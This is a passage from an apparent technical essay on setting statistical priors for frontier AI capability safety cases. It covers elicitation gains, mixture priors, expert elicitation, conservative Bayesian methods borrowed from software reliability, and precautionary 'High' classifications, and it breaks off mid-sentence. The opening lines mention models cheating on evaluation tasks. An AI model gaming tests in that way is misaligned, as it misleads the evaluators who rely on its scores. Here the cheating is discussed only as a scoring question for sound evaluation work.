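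For an inability argument, counting cheating as failure is the least cautious choice, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success may overestimate the model's capability. If any of the analogous models cheated, the developer should calculate the prior under both rules and report both exceedance probabilities.

### Turning an elicitation gain into a shift and a variance

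AISI has measured one kind of elicitation gain directly, by giving models larger budgets of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Models needed budgets of at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks, and some tasks needed up to 50 million. The Decoder reports a gain of around 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions.

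The developer first converts these results to shifts in log-odds from the centre of its own prior, which is 31% in the running example. If the 25% is a relative increase, it would raise 31% to 38%, a shift of 0.34. The 22% gain gives a shift of 0.30, and adding eight percentage points, as the cyber result suggests, gives 0.35. A shift of about 0.34 for a tenfold increase in budget is therefore a reasonable starting point. But if the 25% means percentage points, the shift would be about 1.0, which would move the centre of the prior past the 50% threshold. A developer relying on a published gain should find out whether it is relative or in percentage points.

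Suppose the developer tested all five models with 1 million tokens per task, and users might spend anything up to 100 million. Let K be the number of tenfold increases in budget, and b the gain from each. The total gain is then g = bK. If b and K are independent,

E[g] = E[b] × E[K]

Var(g) = (E[b]² + Var(b)) × (E[K]² + Var(K)) − E[g]²

If every K from 0 to 2 is equally likely, K has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/3. For b, the developer might use a mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of half that, 0.17. This standard deviation is a judgement that allows for differences between kinds of task and between models. These differences can be large, since AISI found that newer models were better than older ones at using extra tokens. If the target is newer than the five models, 0.34 may be too low.

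The gain then has a mean of 0.34 and a variance of 0.077. Adding the mean moves the prior's centre from −0.82 to −0.48, or from 31% to 38%. Adding the variance to the prior's 0.095 gives 0.172, so the standard deviation rises from 0.31 to 0.41. The table shows the effect of each change.

| Adjustment for elicitation | Centre | Standard deviation in log-odds | Chance above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 0.31 | 0.4% |
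| Widening only | 31% | 0.41 | 2.4% |
| Shift only | 38% | 0.31 | 6% |
| Both | 38% | 0.41 | 12% |

When all the known differences suggest that the untested model is more capable, the developer has to raise the centre of the prior as well as widen it. Widening a symmetrical prior puts half of the extra uncertainty below the centre, and a larger budget is very unlikely to make a model less capable. A developer who only widened the prior would report 2.4% and might wrongly think this was cautious.

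The 12% also depends heavily on the budget that the safety case has to cover. With exactly 10 million tokens it would be about 9%, and with 100 million about 38%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a relevant line from one developer's framework, which says that elicitation resources should be "extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models". The paper credits the framework for this but calls for more detail about those resources, including the compute for fine-tuning. Without such figures, a reviewer can't check the range of K.

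An allowance for a larger budget doesn't cover other forms of elicitation, such as better prompts, fine-tuning or new tools. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites a 2024 finding by METR that elicitation made much more difference than model version on certain agentic tasks. If that still holds, the total allowance for elicitation should be clearly larger than τ.

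All the analogous models have the same shortfall in elicitation. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) warn that under-elicitation would make many estimates of the risk of harm too low at once, and they expect the probability of under-elicitation to matter more than any other parameter. The best remedy is to rerun one or two of the analogous models with the largest realistic budget and use the gain measured on the hazardous tasks themselves.

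### The mixture prior

Sometimes the developer can't estimate a difference at all. The target may have been through a new kind of training whose effect on hazardous tasks nobody has measured. It will probably perform much like the other models, but if it doesn't, their scores are a poor guide. A mixture prior represents this by giving most of its weight to the prior from the analogous models and the rest to a much wider distribution:

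θ₆ ~ (1 − w) × N(m, s²) + w × N(m, v²)

Here m and s are the centre and standard deviation of the original prior, v is the standard deviation of the wide component, and w is its weight, the probability that the analogy fails. The formula takes a weighted average of two probability distributions, not of two values of the target's capability.

In the running example, let w be 10% and v be 1.5. The wide component then puts 95% of its probability on success rates between 2% and 89%, so it says very little about the target. The exceedance probability takes three steps:

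1. The original prior gives a 0.4% chance of exceeding 50%. Multiplying by 0.9 gives just under 0.4%.
2. For the wide component, the threshold is 0.82/1.5, or 0.55, standard deviations above the centre. The chance of exceeding it is 29%, and multiplying by 0.1 gives 2.9%.
3. The total is about 3.3%.

The exceedance probability rises about eightfold, and nearly all of it now comes from the wide component. Most of the prior is still concentrated around 31%, which a single wider bell curve can't achieve. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.44 would also give a 3.3% chance of exceeding this threshold, but its chance of a success rate above 70% would be 0.009%, compared with about 1.3% under the mixture.

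A standard deviation is therefore a poor summary of a mixture. For this mixture it is 0.56, and a reviewer who saw only that number and assumed a normal distribution would calculate an exceedance probability of 7%, about twice the correct figure. For thresholds far above the centre, the same assumption would make the probability too low.

The weight of the wide component matters more than its exact width. Doubling the weight to 20% gives an exceedance probability of 6.2%, while keeping it at 10% and changing v to 1.0 or 2.0 gives 2.4% or 3.8%. Giving the wide component the same centre as the original prior assumes that, if the analogy fails, the target is as likely to be weaker than expected as stronger. That assumption is too optimistic if the likely reason for failure is that the target was trained with a more powerful method. Centring the wide component on the threshold instead raises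 the exceedance probability to 5.4%.

### Defending the 10%

The 10% is the probability that the five scores are misleading, so it can't be calculated from them. One way to support it is to count how often similar analogies have failed. The developer first defines failure, for example as a true capability more than 1.0 in log-odds from the forecast, and then checks past models that had a comparable set of predecessors.

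If the developer starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then finds no failures among n past cases, the expected probability of failure in the next case is 1/(n + 2). Eight cases without a failure would therefore justify a weight of 10%. A weight of 1% would require 98 such cases, which few developers could find. The calculation also assumes that the new target is no more unusual than the past ones, so the weight should be higher if the target is the first to use a new training method.

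The developer can also start from the decision and calculate the largest weight on the wide component that the safety case allows. With that component centred at 31%, the limit is about 16% if the safety case allows a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, and about 2% if it allows only a 1% chance. The reviewer then has to judge only whether the weight is below the limit, which is easier than estimating the weight itself. Someone who can't say whether it should be 8% or 12% may still be confident that it is below 16%, and equally confident that nobody could show it to be below 2%. The first test results will change the weight, but until then the developer has to defend it by argument.

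### Counting the same doubt twice

With so many adjustments, a developer can easily count the same doubt more than once. Suppose it makes one adjustment because the five models had too small a token budget in their tests, and another because users will have a larger budget after release. Both adjustments account for the same gap between the 1 million tokens used in the tests and the number users will use. Counting the gain from the previous calculation twice would move the centre to 47% and raise the exceedance probability from 12% to 39%.

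The back-test errors from the previous section can also overlap with these adjustments. If successive models in the back-test had different training methods, the errors already include the usual effect of changes in training, and adding a separate variance for ordinary changes would count that effect twice. But if the developer ran every model with the same harness and budget, the errors don't include the effect of better elicitation, so that adjustment is still necessary.

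Student's t distribution and the mixture prior, by contrast, cover separate doubts. The first allows for how poorly five scores determine τ, and the second for the possibility that the five models are the wrong evidence. Using Student's t for the main component and keeping the 10% weight gives an exceedance probability of about 6%. To avoid counting a doubt twice, the developer can list each one beside the single term that covers it. For instance, if better elicitation already has its own shift and variance, it shouldn't also be a reason for the 10% weight.

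### Asking experts for a spread

When there is little data on a difference, the developer may have to ask experts. Asking them directly for a standard deviation in log-odds rarely works, so it is better to ask for quantiles, such as the success rate that the target has only a 5% chance of exceeding, and calculate the spread from the answers.

Murray and colleagues use questions from the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). They ask experts, in order, for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the range contains the true value. Asking for the extremes first is meant to stop experts from settling on a best guess and adding too narrow a margin around it. The table shows how two invented experts might answer for the sixth model. The last two rows are calculated using a bell curve in log-odds.

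| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest plausible success rate | 20% | 22% |
| Highest plausible success rate | 55% | 42% |
| Best guess | 35% | 31% |
| Confidence in the range | 80% | 90% |
| Standard deviation in log-odds | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Chance above 50% | 16% | 0.3% |

Expert A's range is 1.59 wide in log-odds. The middle 80% of a normal distribution is 2.56 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation is 1.59/2.56, or 0.62. If the expert had given a 90% range instead, the divisor would be 3.29.

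The developer then has to combine the experts' answers. Murray and colleagues let the experts discuss their first estimates and revise them privately, without having to agree. They give every expert equal weight in a mixture of the final distributions. For A and B, the mixture gives an exceedance probability of 8%. Averaging the two distributions' centres and standard deviations would give 6%, because it removes some of the disagreement between the experts.

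The two best-known alternatives combine opinions differently. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts also begin with private judgements, but a facilitator then helps them agree on one distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion. In Roger Cooke's classical model, experts also answer calibration questions from their field, with answers the analyst already knows. Experts get more weight if their intervals contain the truth about as often as they should and are narrow enough to be useful. SHELF makes good use of experts' reasoning, but a confident speaker can sway the group. Cooke's method is less open to that but needs good calibration questions.

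Calibration questions matter because experts often give ranges that are too narrow. A developer can write such questions from its own records, asking for older models' scores on tasks whose results the expert hasn't seen. Suppose expert B gives 90% ranges for 20 such scores and only 12 contain the true value. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly less than once in 2,000 attempts. If errors follow a bell curve, ranges that contain the true value 60% of the time need to be about twice as wide to contain it 90% of the time. Doubling B's spread raises B's exceedance probability from 0.3% to about 8%. Ten questions would be too few for a firm conclusion, since even a well-calibrated expert would miss three or more about 7% of the time.

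Murray and colleagues give their experts simple calibration exercises and have experienced forecasters question their reasoning. To check whether a reviewer would notice bad estimates, they also falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a cyberattack scenario and gave it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is mildly encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, who knew that some values might be false, and the changes were between 20 and 65 percentage points. It doesn't show that experts can tell a spread of 0.3 from one of 0.6.

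Their process also takes experts up to a month of part-time work for one risk model. To save time, they tried having a language model play five different cybersecurity experts. Its instructions include the sentence "Historically you have been overconfident." Its estimates agreed closely with those of one of two groups of human experts. But the five simulated experts are likely to share errors because they come from one model, so agreement among them would be weak evidence for a narrow spread.

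Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges describe uncertainty about an average, not the full range of possible outcomes, so they probably underestimate risks with heavy tails. An expert who is asked "How well do models like this perform?" may likewise give the narrower range for the average model. The question should specify the target, its tools and its budget, and whether to allow for improvements after release, so that the developer doesn't add them a second time.

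### Setting a prior from a system's components

Another approach starts from what the developer knows about how the target was built. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a framework for monitoring an AI system's risk during use, beginning with separate priors for the system's datasets, hardware and model. The dataset prior reflects properties such as the source and quality of the data, the hardware prior includes computing power and memory, and the model prior includes robustness and interpretability. Banerjee and Raju compare rating a dataset to rating a film, which a board judges before any audience has seen it.

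These are sensible things to consider, but the framework has no rule for turning them into numbers. It leaves the method to each field and requires only that the prior express the component's relative expected risk. A developer who knows the target has twice as much memory as its predecessors would still not know how far to move the prior's centre or how much to widen its spread.

The worked example doesn't fill this gap. It concerns an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines, and Banerjee and Raju say that its probability distributions are assumed, not estimated from data. After an unusual answer, the dataset's risk follows a bell curve with mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.25. The risk rating is the probability that this risk is above zero, which is 97.7%, and any rating above 90% triggers the strongest intervention. If the standard deviation were 0.50, the rating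 would be 84% and the system would choose a milder intervention. The choice of intervention therefore depends on the assumed spread, and the example gives no reason to prefer 0.25 to 0.50.

*CENTRY* also contains many mathematical guarantees, but they don't ensure that the starting numbers are right. One theorem shows that the prior remains a valid probability distribution as the system updates it, but this also holds for a badly chosen prior. Another limits the chance of exceeding a risk budget, provided that the estimated probabilities are accurate to within a known error. The developer of an untested system has yet to establish that accuracy. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that they haven't tested the framework experimentally and that constructing informative priors for complex systems is an open problem. They suggest using wide priors with sensitivity checks where knowledge is weak.

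*CENTRY* estimates risk rather than capability, so a developer couldn't use its priors directly in an inability argument. Its list of components could still help the developer decide whether the analogy might fail. To calculate the size of the shift for a component, the developer would need tested models that differ in that component and would have to fit a slope to their scores, as with training compute.

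## What can be claimed from very few analogous models

The priors so far are all based on counting the running example's five models as separate pieces of evidence. That overstates the evidence if one developer built them all. Models from one company often share training data, code and methods, so whatever makes one of them weak at the hazardous tasks probably weakens the others too. A developer with so few analogous models needs to know how much evidence they provide, and what it can still claim if true capabilities don't follow a bell curve.

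### How many separate cases there are

Suppose the capabilities of any two models have a correlation of r. The average of n such models is then as uncertain as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent models. For five models with a correlation of 0.5, this effective number is 5/3, or about 1.7. Adding more models of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

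| Correlation between models | Effective number for 5 models | For 20 models | For unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | Unlimited |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The correlation is the share of the variation between models that comes from what the group has in common. A developer can estimate it from a larger group of models by several companies, by dividing the variance between companies by the total variance. It may be modest on ordinary benchmarks, since removing models by the same company made no clear difference to BenchPress's predictions. But successive checkpoints of one training run could easily have a correlation of 0.9.

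Correlation between the models' scores does no harm if the target shares the features they have in common. A sixth model built by the same company with the same methods is probably weak or strong for the same reasons as the other five, so the original prior still applies. Correlation becomes a problem when the target comes from a different company, or when its developer has replaced the old training methods. The effect of the common features can't be estimated from the five scores, because those features shift all five together.

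With a correlation of 0.5, the τ² of 0.071 in the running example is only half the total variance of about 0.143. For a target from another company, the prior's variance has three parts: 0.143 for the target itself, 0.143/1.67 = 0.086 for the average of the five models, and 0.010 for sampling error. These add up to 0.24, so the standard deviation is 0.49 instead of 0.31, and the chance that the target is above the 50% threshold rises from 0.4% to 4.7%.

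### When there is only one analogous model

A single model provides no information about τ, because there is no other model to compare it with. Suppose the developer has one tested model, which solved 31 of the 100 tasks. The centre of the prior is then 31%, and its variance in log-odds is 2τ² + 0.047. The τ² counts twice because the tested model and the target can each differ from the average model of their kind. The 0.047 is the sampling variance of the tested model's score.

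| Assumed τ | Standard deviation of the prior | Chance that the target is above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.1% |
| 0.27 | 0.44 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 14% |
| 1 | 1.43 | 29% |

The same test result is consistent with every row. A half-normal prior on τ with scale 0.5 gives an exceedance probability of about 10%, compared with 2.8% when the developer had five scores to update that prior. With one analogous model, the reported probability depends mainly on the developer's outside evidence about τ, so a reviewer should ask for that evidence first.

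### Limits that don't need a bell curve

The one-in-six check for exchangeability also limits what can be claimed from a few models. A target that is exchangeable with n tested models has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring higher than all of them on the same tasks, which is 17% for five models. This holds for any distribution of capability and any correlation between the models, provided the target shares both. A developer that claimed inability whenever the threshold was above the best of five scores would therefore do so wrongly in at most one in six assessments. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 99 analogous models.

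The rule is crude because it uses only the order of the scores. The best of the five models solved 41% of the tasks, and the limit would be 17% whether the threshold was 50% or 95%. The limit also describes how often the procedure fails, as judged before anyone sees the scores, so a particular set of scores can justify more or less confidence. For a new flagship model that its developer expects to beat its predecessors, 17% is too low.

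A limit that does use the distance to the threshold comes from Cantelli's inequality. If a distribution has mean m and standard deviation s, then whatever its shape,

P(θ ≥ m + ks) ≤ 1/(1 + k²)

In the running example, the threshold is 2.65 standard deviations above the centre, so the exceedance probability can be as high as 12%. The only distribution that reaches this limit gives the target an 88% chance of solving about 28% of the tasks and a 12% chance of solving exactly 50%. A new training method might do very little or produce a large jump, so this belief isn't absurd for an AI model, though it would be odd for most quantities. A developer that can rule out a second peak can use a one-sided version of the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality, which reduces the limit to 5.5%.

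| Assumptions about the target | Chance that it is above 50% |
|---|---|
| Bell curve, with τ exactly 0.27 | 0.4% |
| Bell curve, with τ estimated from five scores (Student's t) | About 4% |
| Known mean and standard deviation, and a single peak | Up to 5.5% |
| Known mean and standard deviation only | Up to 12% |
| Exchangeability only | Up to 17%, before seeing the scores |

The difference between 0.4% and 12% comes entirely from an assumption about the distribution's shape, which five scores are too few to test. Cantelli's inequality also assumes that the standard deviation is known, and here it isn't. If τ were 0.6, the standard deviation would be 0.66 and the limit would rise to 39%. To claim a limit of 1% without assuming a shape, a developer would need a threshold ten standard deviations above the centre, which is a success rate of 90% in the running example.

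### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have a similar problem. They may have good evidence for a few statements about a system's reliability but no good reason to choose a particular prior. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then searches all the priors consistent with them for the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. Cantelli's limit is the result of such a search when the only stated beliefs are a mean and a standard deviation.

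Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced ...*, explain the method using systems that act only on demand, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. The assessor wants to know the probability that the system fails when called upon. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that this probability is at most 0.0001, perhaps because the developers followed a strict standard, but claims nothing more about it.

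Before any testing, the worst prior consistent with this belief puts 90% of its weight on exactly 0.0001 and the other 10% on certain failure. The expected failure probability is then about 10%. If the system handles n test demands without a failure, certain failure is no longer possible. The worst prior now puts the 10% on some value z that is high enough to do damage but low enough for the system to have had a fair chance of passing the tests. With y = 0.0001 and α = 0.1, the expected failure probability after testing is

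[y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − α) + z(1 − z)ⁿα] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − α) + (1 − z)ⁿα]

and the method chooses the z that makes it largest. After ten successful tests, the worst case falls from 10% to 0.38%. After 1,000 tests, z is about 0.0011 and the worst case is 0.014%. It can never fall below 0.01%, because the assessor never claimed that the system was better than that.

So the method needs test results to turn a weak belief into a useful claim. Without them, an assessor who states a 3% chance that the system exceeds the threshold gets 3% back as the worst case. Searching for the worst prior before testing is useful only when the stated beliefs are about something other than that chance, such as the mean and standard deviation or the capability of a different system.

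### A replacement that is thought to be better

Littlewood and colleagues' main result concerns a different case, in which a new system B replaces an old system A that has a long record in the same role. The assessor believes, with confidence c, that B's failure probability is no higher than A's. Many regulators already accept informal arguments of this kind. French railway law requires a change to leave safety "at least equivalent" to what it was, and the US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The EU's rule for "similarly safe or safer" AI models follows the same pattern.

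Suppose the assessor is also 1 − α confident that A's failure probability is at most p. Before anyone tests B, its expected failure probability could be as high as

1 − (c − α)(1 − p)

as long as c is greater than α. With p = 0.001, α = 1% and c = 90%, this comes to 11%. The two beliefs guarantee only an 89% chance that both are true, in which case B fails at most once in 1,000 demands. In the other 11% of cases, nothing the assessor has said prevents B from failing every time. Even an assessor with no doubt about either belief can't get below 0.001, because "no worse than A" allows B to be exactly as bad as A.

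Testing B helps, but how much it helps depends on what the assessor can say about A. The table shows the worst-case expected number of failures per million demands when B has passed all its tests and c is 90%.

| Beliefs about the old system | After 1,000 tests | After 10,000 tests | With unlimited tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% confident of at most 1,000 failures per million | 1,040 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
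| The same, and 50% confident that it never fails | 360 | 37 | 0 |
| A complete distribution, with an average of 1,000 per million | 673 | 261 | 105 |

In the first row, testing soon stops making a difference. Littlewood and colleagues call this "an unhelpfully bullish way to be cautious". To remedy it, they propose that the assessor say how likely A is to be *much* better than the stated bound. If A might be perfect and B is probably no worse, then B might be perfect too, and a long run of successes makes that increasingly likely.

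The most useful result from Littlewood and colleagues applies when the assessor knows A's complete distribution and is certain that B is no worse. Using A's distribution as the prior for B is cautious before testing, since it gives B no credit for being better, but it becomes optimistic once B starts passing tests. The table again gives expected failures per million. The last column comes from their work, and the middle column is the ordinary Bayesian calculation for the same beta distribution, a standard choice for failure probabilities.

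| Tests passed by the new system | Using the old system's distribution as the prior | Worst case consistent with "no worse" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 999 |
| 1,000 | 473 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 138 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 26 |

After 100,000 tests, the apparently cautious prior understates the worst case by a factor of about three. A's distribution includes some very high failure probabilities, and B's successes rule those out quickly, which makes B look good. But B might be better than A only in being moderately bad when A is terrible, and a moderately bad system is much more likely to pass the tests. The worst prior therefore moves all the weight above some value z down to z and leaves the rest unchanged.

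A developer could easily make the same mistake with AI models. Suppose the developer is certain that a small model is no more capable than its tested sibling, so it uses the sibling's distribution as the small model's prior and then updates it on a few failed tasks. In the worst case, the small model is just above the threshold whenever its sibling is anywhere above it. A model just above the threshold will fail more tasks than a very strong one, so the developer's updated exceedance probability would be too low.

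The value of c also greatly affects how much testing is needed. With a c of 90%, a claim of 114 failures per million requires 100,000 successful tests, compared with about 40,000 under a classical calculation that ignores the old system. With a c of 100%, 100,000 tests support a claim of 26 per million, for which the classical calculation requires about 175,000. Relying on the old system can therefore either increase or reduce the number of tests needed. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on c.

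### From failure rates to capabilities

These results treat a safety system as "better" if it fails less often. To use them in an inability argument, a developer has to treat the less capable model as the better one. The belief that the target is no more capable than a tested model is plausible for a smaller sibling but usually false for a new flagship. When c is near zero, the method cannot rule out any level of capability.

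The final quantity also changes. A safety engineer can use the expected failure probability directly, but a developer needs the chance that the target is above a threshold. If the tested model has a chance α of being above the threshold, and the developer has confidence c that the target is no more capable, then the target's exceedance probability is at most

α + (1 − c)

Suppose the target is a smaller sibling of the model that solved 41% of the tasks. Considering sampling error alone, there is about a 4% chance that the larger model's true success rate is above 50%. If the developer is 95% confident that the target is no more capable than the larger model, the target has at most a 9% chance of being above that threshold. The formula requires no assumption about τ or the shape of any distribution. Of the 9 percentage points, 5 come from the developer's doubt about the ranking. A reviewer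 should probably concentrate on that doubt, because two models often swap places between benchmarks.

Reliability engineers try to draw their tests at random from the demands a system will meet in use, but people who misuse an AI model choose the tasks it is good at, retry the ones it fails, and can improve its tools. A low average success rate on a fixed set of hazardous tasks is therefore weaker evidence of safety than successful shutdowns in the same number of reliability tests.

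Littlewood and colleagues point out that their mathematics also applies when one system moves to a new environment, if the assessor believes the new environment is no more stressful than the old. Their example of this belief being wrong is the inertial platform of the Ariane IV rocket, which engineers reused in Ariane V. For an AI model, the equivalent belief is that users' tools and prompts are no more effective than the developer's, and it is often wrong.

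Reliability calculations usually assume that tests are independent as well. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that this assumption can make the results extremely optimistic. In the most extreme case it considers, every test has the same outcome as the one before, so a thousand successes provide no more evidence than one. Hazardous tasks often come in groups that need the same skill, and a model without that skill may fail every task in the group.

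### A set of priors or one wide prior

A developer that doesn't trust any single prior can report one very wide prior, or a set of priors (which statisticians call a credal set) and the range of results they produce. In the running example, the set could contain every bell curve centred on 31% with τ between 0.27 and 0.6. The exceedance probability then ranges from 0.4% to 11%. The half-normal prior for τ with scale 0.5 averages over values like these and gives 2.8%.

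If the safety case allows a 15% chance of exceeding the threshold, the whole set passes, and nobody has to settle the value of τ. If it allows 0.1%, the whole set fails. If it allows 5%, the single prior passes but part of the set fails, so the decision depends on τ, which the developer doesn't know. Reporting only the 2.8% would hide this, because the figure would look the same if the developer had measured τ precisely. A wide prior isn't always cautious, as the half-Cauchy prior for τ showed.

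*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) distinguishes two uses of such sets of priors. Robust Bayesian analysis calculates the highest and lowest answers, and the gap between them shows how much the choice of prior matters. Conservative inference uses only the worst answer, to check whether it is acceptable. A developer can use the worst answer to decide whether the claim passes and the gap to judge how much it would help to gather more evidence about τ.

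Sets of priors have disadvantages too. The worst prior in a set usually puts all its weight on a few exact values, a distribution nobody believes. Salako and Muhammad accept this, and say that the assessor's actual beliefs are the constraints on the set. They also stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular question and particular observations. A developer who has found the worst prior for the exceedance probability therefore can't reuse it to calculate expected harm.

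With some sets of priors, the estimate also changes very slowly with new data, or not at all, as when 10,000 successful tests could not bring the estimate for the new safety system below 1,000 failures per million. A single prior that gives some weight to every possible value avoids this problem. As the assessor adds more constraints, the set's answer approaches that of an ordinary single prior, so the assessor can choose how much to specify. But how cautious the answer is depends on the set's limits. If the developer had set the upper limit on τ at 0.4, the upper end of the range would have been 3.7%, and the safety case would have passed at 5%. The developer therefore has to justify that limit, just as it would a single prior.

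### Whether to state a number at all

Some safety engineers think numbers like these do more harm than good. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve methods for calculating how confident a reader should be in a safety case. They reproduced the published examples where they could, changed the inputs, and found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods.

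In one example, Graydon and Holloway took a safety case covering 21 hazards and replaced good evidence about one of them with strongly negative evidence. Calculated support for the claim that the system was safe fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. When they described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing anything about the system, support fell to 0.08. In another method, cutting confidence in the completeness of the list of hazards from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence in safety only from 90% to 86%. They concluded that nobody had shown these methods to be trustworthy enough for decisions about releasing critical systems. They also warned that readers may trust an assessment more when it is given as a precise figure than when the same judgement is given in words.

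Graydon and Holloway studied confidence in whole arguments, but some of their tests are just as useful for capability priors. Their example with the 19 hazards shows that a result shouldn't depend on how the analyst divides things up. The basic method in the running example fails this test. Suppose the developer has two nearly identical checkpoints of each of the five models and counts them as ten models, so each of the five scores appears twice. The exceedance probability falls from 0.4% to 0.09% with a bell curve, and from about 4% to 0.7% with Student's t, although the developer has learned almost nothing new. Using the effective number of models prevents this error, but only if somebody notices that the models are near-copies.

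Graydon and Holloway also suggest checking whether different analysts get similar results, and whether high confidence goes with fewer accidents. The second check is hard in most industries because accidents are rare and safety cases are usually confidential. It is easier for capability estimates, because developers eventually test most models and can compare the results with the forecasts. I think this is the best reason to treat capability priors more favourably than the methods Graydon and Holloway reviewed, though it applies only to developers that make this comparison.

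In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) analysed failure data from the testing of a command and control system whose programmers fixed each fault as it appeared. Reaching an average of 289 units of running time between failures took 22 times that long in testing. Reaching 1,054 units took 70 times that long, because the remaining faults were rarer and each repair helped less. They concluded that no available method could confirm the most demanding requirements, such as the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for civil aircraft. Better statistics would not solve this, because the problem is a shortage of data. Five analogous models likewise provide too little data to support a claim of 0.1%, however sophisticated the formula.

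Littlewood and Strigini think it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers treat other risks numerically. They object instead to claims that go beyond the evidence, and readers can see that a claim does so only if it is stated precisely enough to check.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) defend using numbers in a supporting role in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. They note that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the invasion's failure. They also accept that numbers can mislead. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on risk estimates that were far too low, despite their engineers' concerns about the seals. In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, reviewers look for objections and check that the argument is logically sound before they calculate confidence.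 They reply to Graydon and Holloway that a claim with very weak evidence would fail these earlier checks, so strong evidence elsewhere could not hide the weakness.

This reply works less well for a capability prior. "The target is below the threshold" is uncertain from the start, so a logical check can't settle it before the calculation. The nearest equivalent is to check the assumptions separately, including whether the models are exchangeable and what would happen if they weren't. Bloomfield and Rushby have a formula for that last question:

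R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

Here P is the probability that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk if it isn't. The mixture prior applies the same formula to capability, with P as the probability that the analogy holds.

Another reason to state a probability is that the decision about safeguards implies one anyway. Let C be the cost of adding strong safeguards and L the expected loss from releasing a model above the threshold without them. If the safeguards would prevent the whole loss, a developer that wants to minimise expected cost should leave them out only when the exceedance probability is below C/L. If L is 100 times C, a developer that leaves them out is acting as if the probability were below 1%. When the probability is stated, reviewers can challenge it, and later tests can show whether the developer's estimates tend to be too low.

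Critics can reasonably answer that acting as if a probability is below 1% isn't evidence that it is 0.4%. The decision only requires comparing the probability with C/L, so a range or an upper limit is often enough. If L is only five times C, the threshold is 20%, and all the figures in the earlier table of assumptions are below it. If L is 100 times C, the threshold is 1%, and only the bell curve with a known τ gives a figure below it. The developer would then be relying on the assumptions for which it has the least evidence, and a safety case that used only the word "unlikely" would hide this.

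### Assuming that the threshold is crossed

A developer that can't support a low enough probability that its model is above the threshold can skip the inability argument and treat the model as if it were above it. OpenAI did this as a precaution in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High in biology and chemistry. In February 2026 it did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first launch treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not claim to have definite evidence that either model had reached the threshold.

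The main advantage is that nobody has to defend the far tail of a prior. In the example where L is 100 times C, the developer would need to show that the probability is below 1%, which it can't do from five models without strong assumptions. Adding the safeguards is then the better choice unless the developer can get more evidence cheaply, for example by testing the target. Adding them is especially good if the developer has already built them for an earlier model, since C is then mostly the cost of running them.

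Unnecessary safeguards can still do considerable harm. Safeguards against misuse in biology or cybersecurity also block or slow some legitimate researchers, including the people who defend computer systems. If the model was below the threshold all along, these restrictions make nobody safer. The developer may never find out, because once the safeguards are in place it has less reason to run the expensive tests that would show they were unnecessary.

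A developer that classifies a model as High also has to change the argument in its safety case. It has to show that the safeguards would stop people from using the model to do the harm, even if they tried hard to get around them, but no longer has to show that the model can't do it. This requires separate tests, and a developer that doesn't run them lacks evidence about its safeguards instead of about the model's capabilities.

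A developer that treats a model as High to be cautious still has to argue that it is below Critical, unless it also takes the precautions for Critical. The higher threshold is further from the centre of the prior, which lowers the probability of exceeding it but makes the estimate depend more on the shape of the tail. In the running example, a second threshold at 70% would be 5.4 standard deviations above the centre. The bell curve gives about a 1 in 30 million chance of exceeding it, while Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound of 3.3%.

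Outsiders also learn less from a precautionary classification. "High" might mean that the developer has seen the model perform dangerous tasks, or only that it couldn't rule out that the model can. Anyone who later uses that model as an analogue for a new system needs to know which, because a label given as a precaution is not evidence that the model was highly capable. The developer can prevent this by publishing the estimate behind the classification, even when it was too uncertain to support an inability argument.

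## Updating the prior when the first test results arrive

A developer can often run a few tests on the target before it can run them all, and then has to combine the prior with those results. The narrower the prior, the less a small test changes the estimate. A prior that is too narrow can outweigh a result that should have stopped the release.

### How many test tasks a prior is worth

For a bell curve in log-odds with standard deviation s, the effective sample size (the number of test tasks the prior is worth) is approximately

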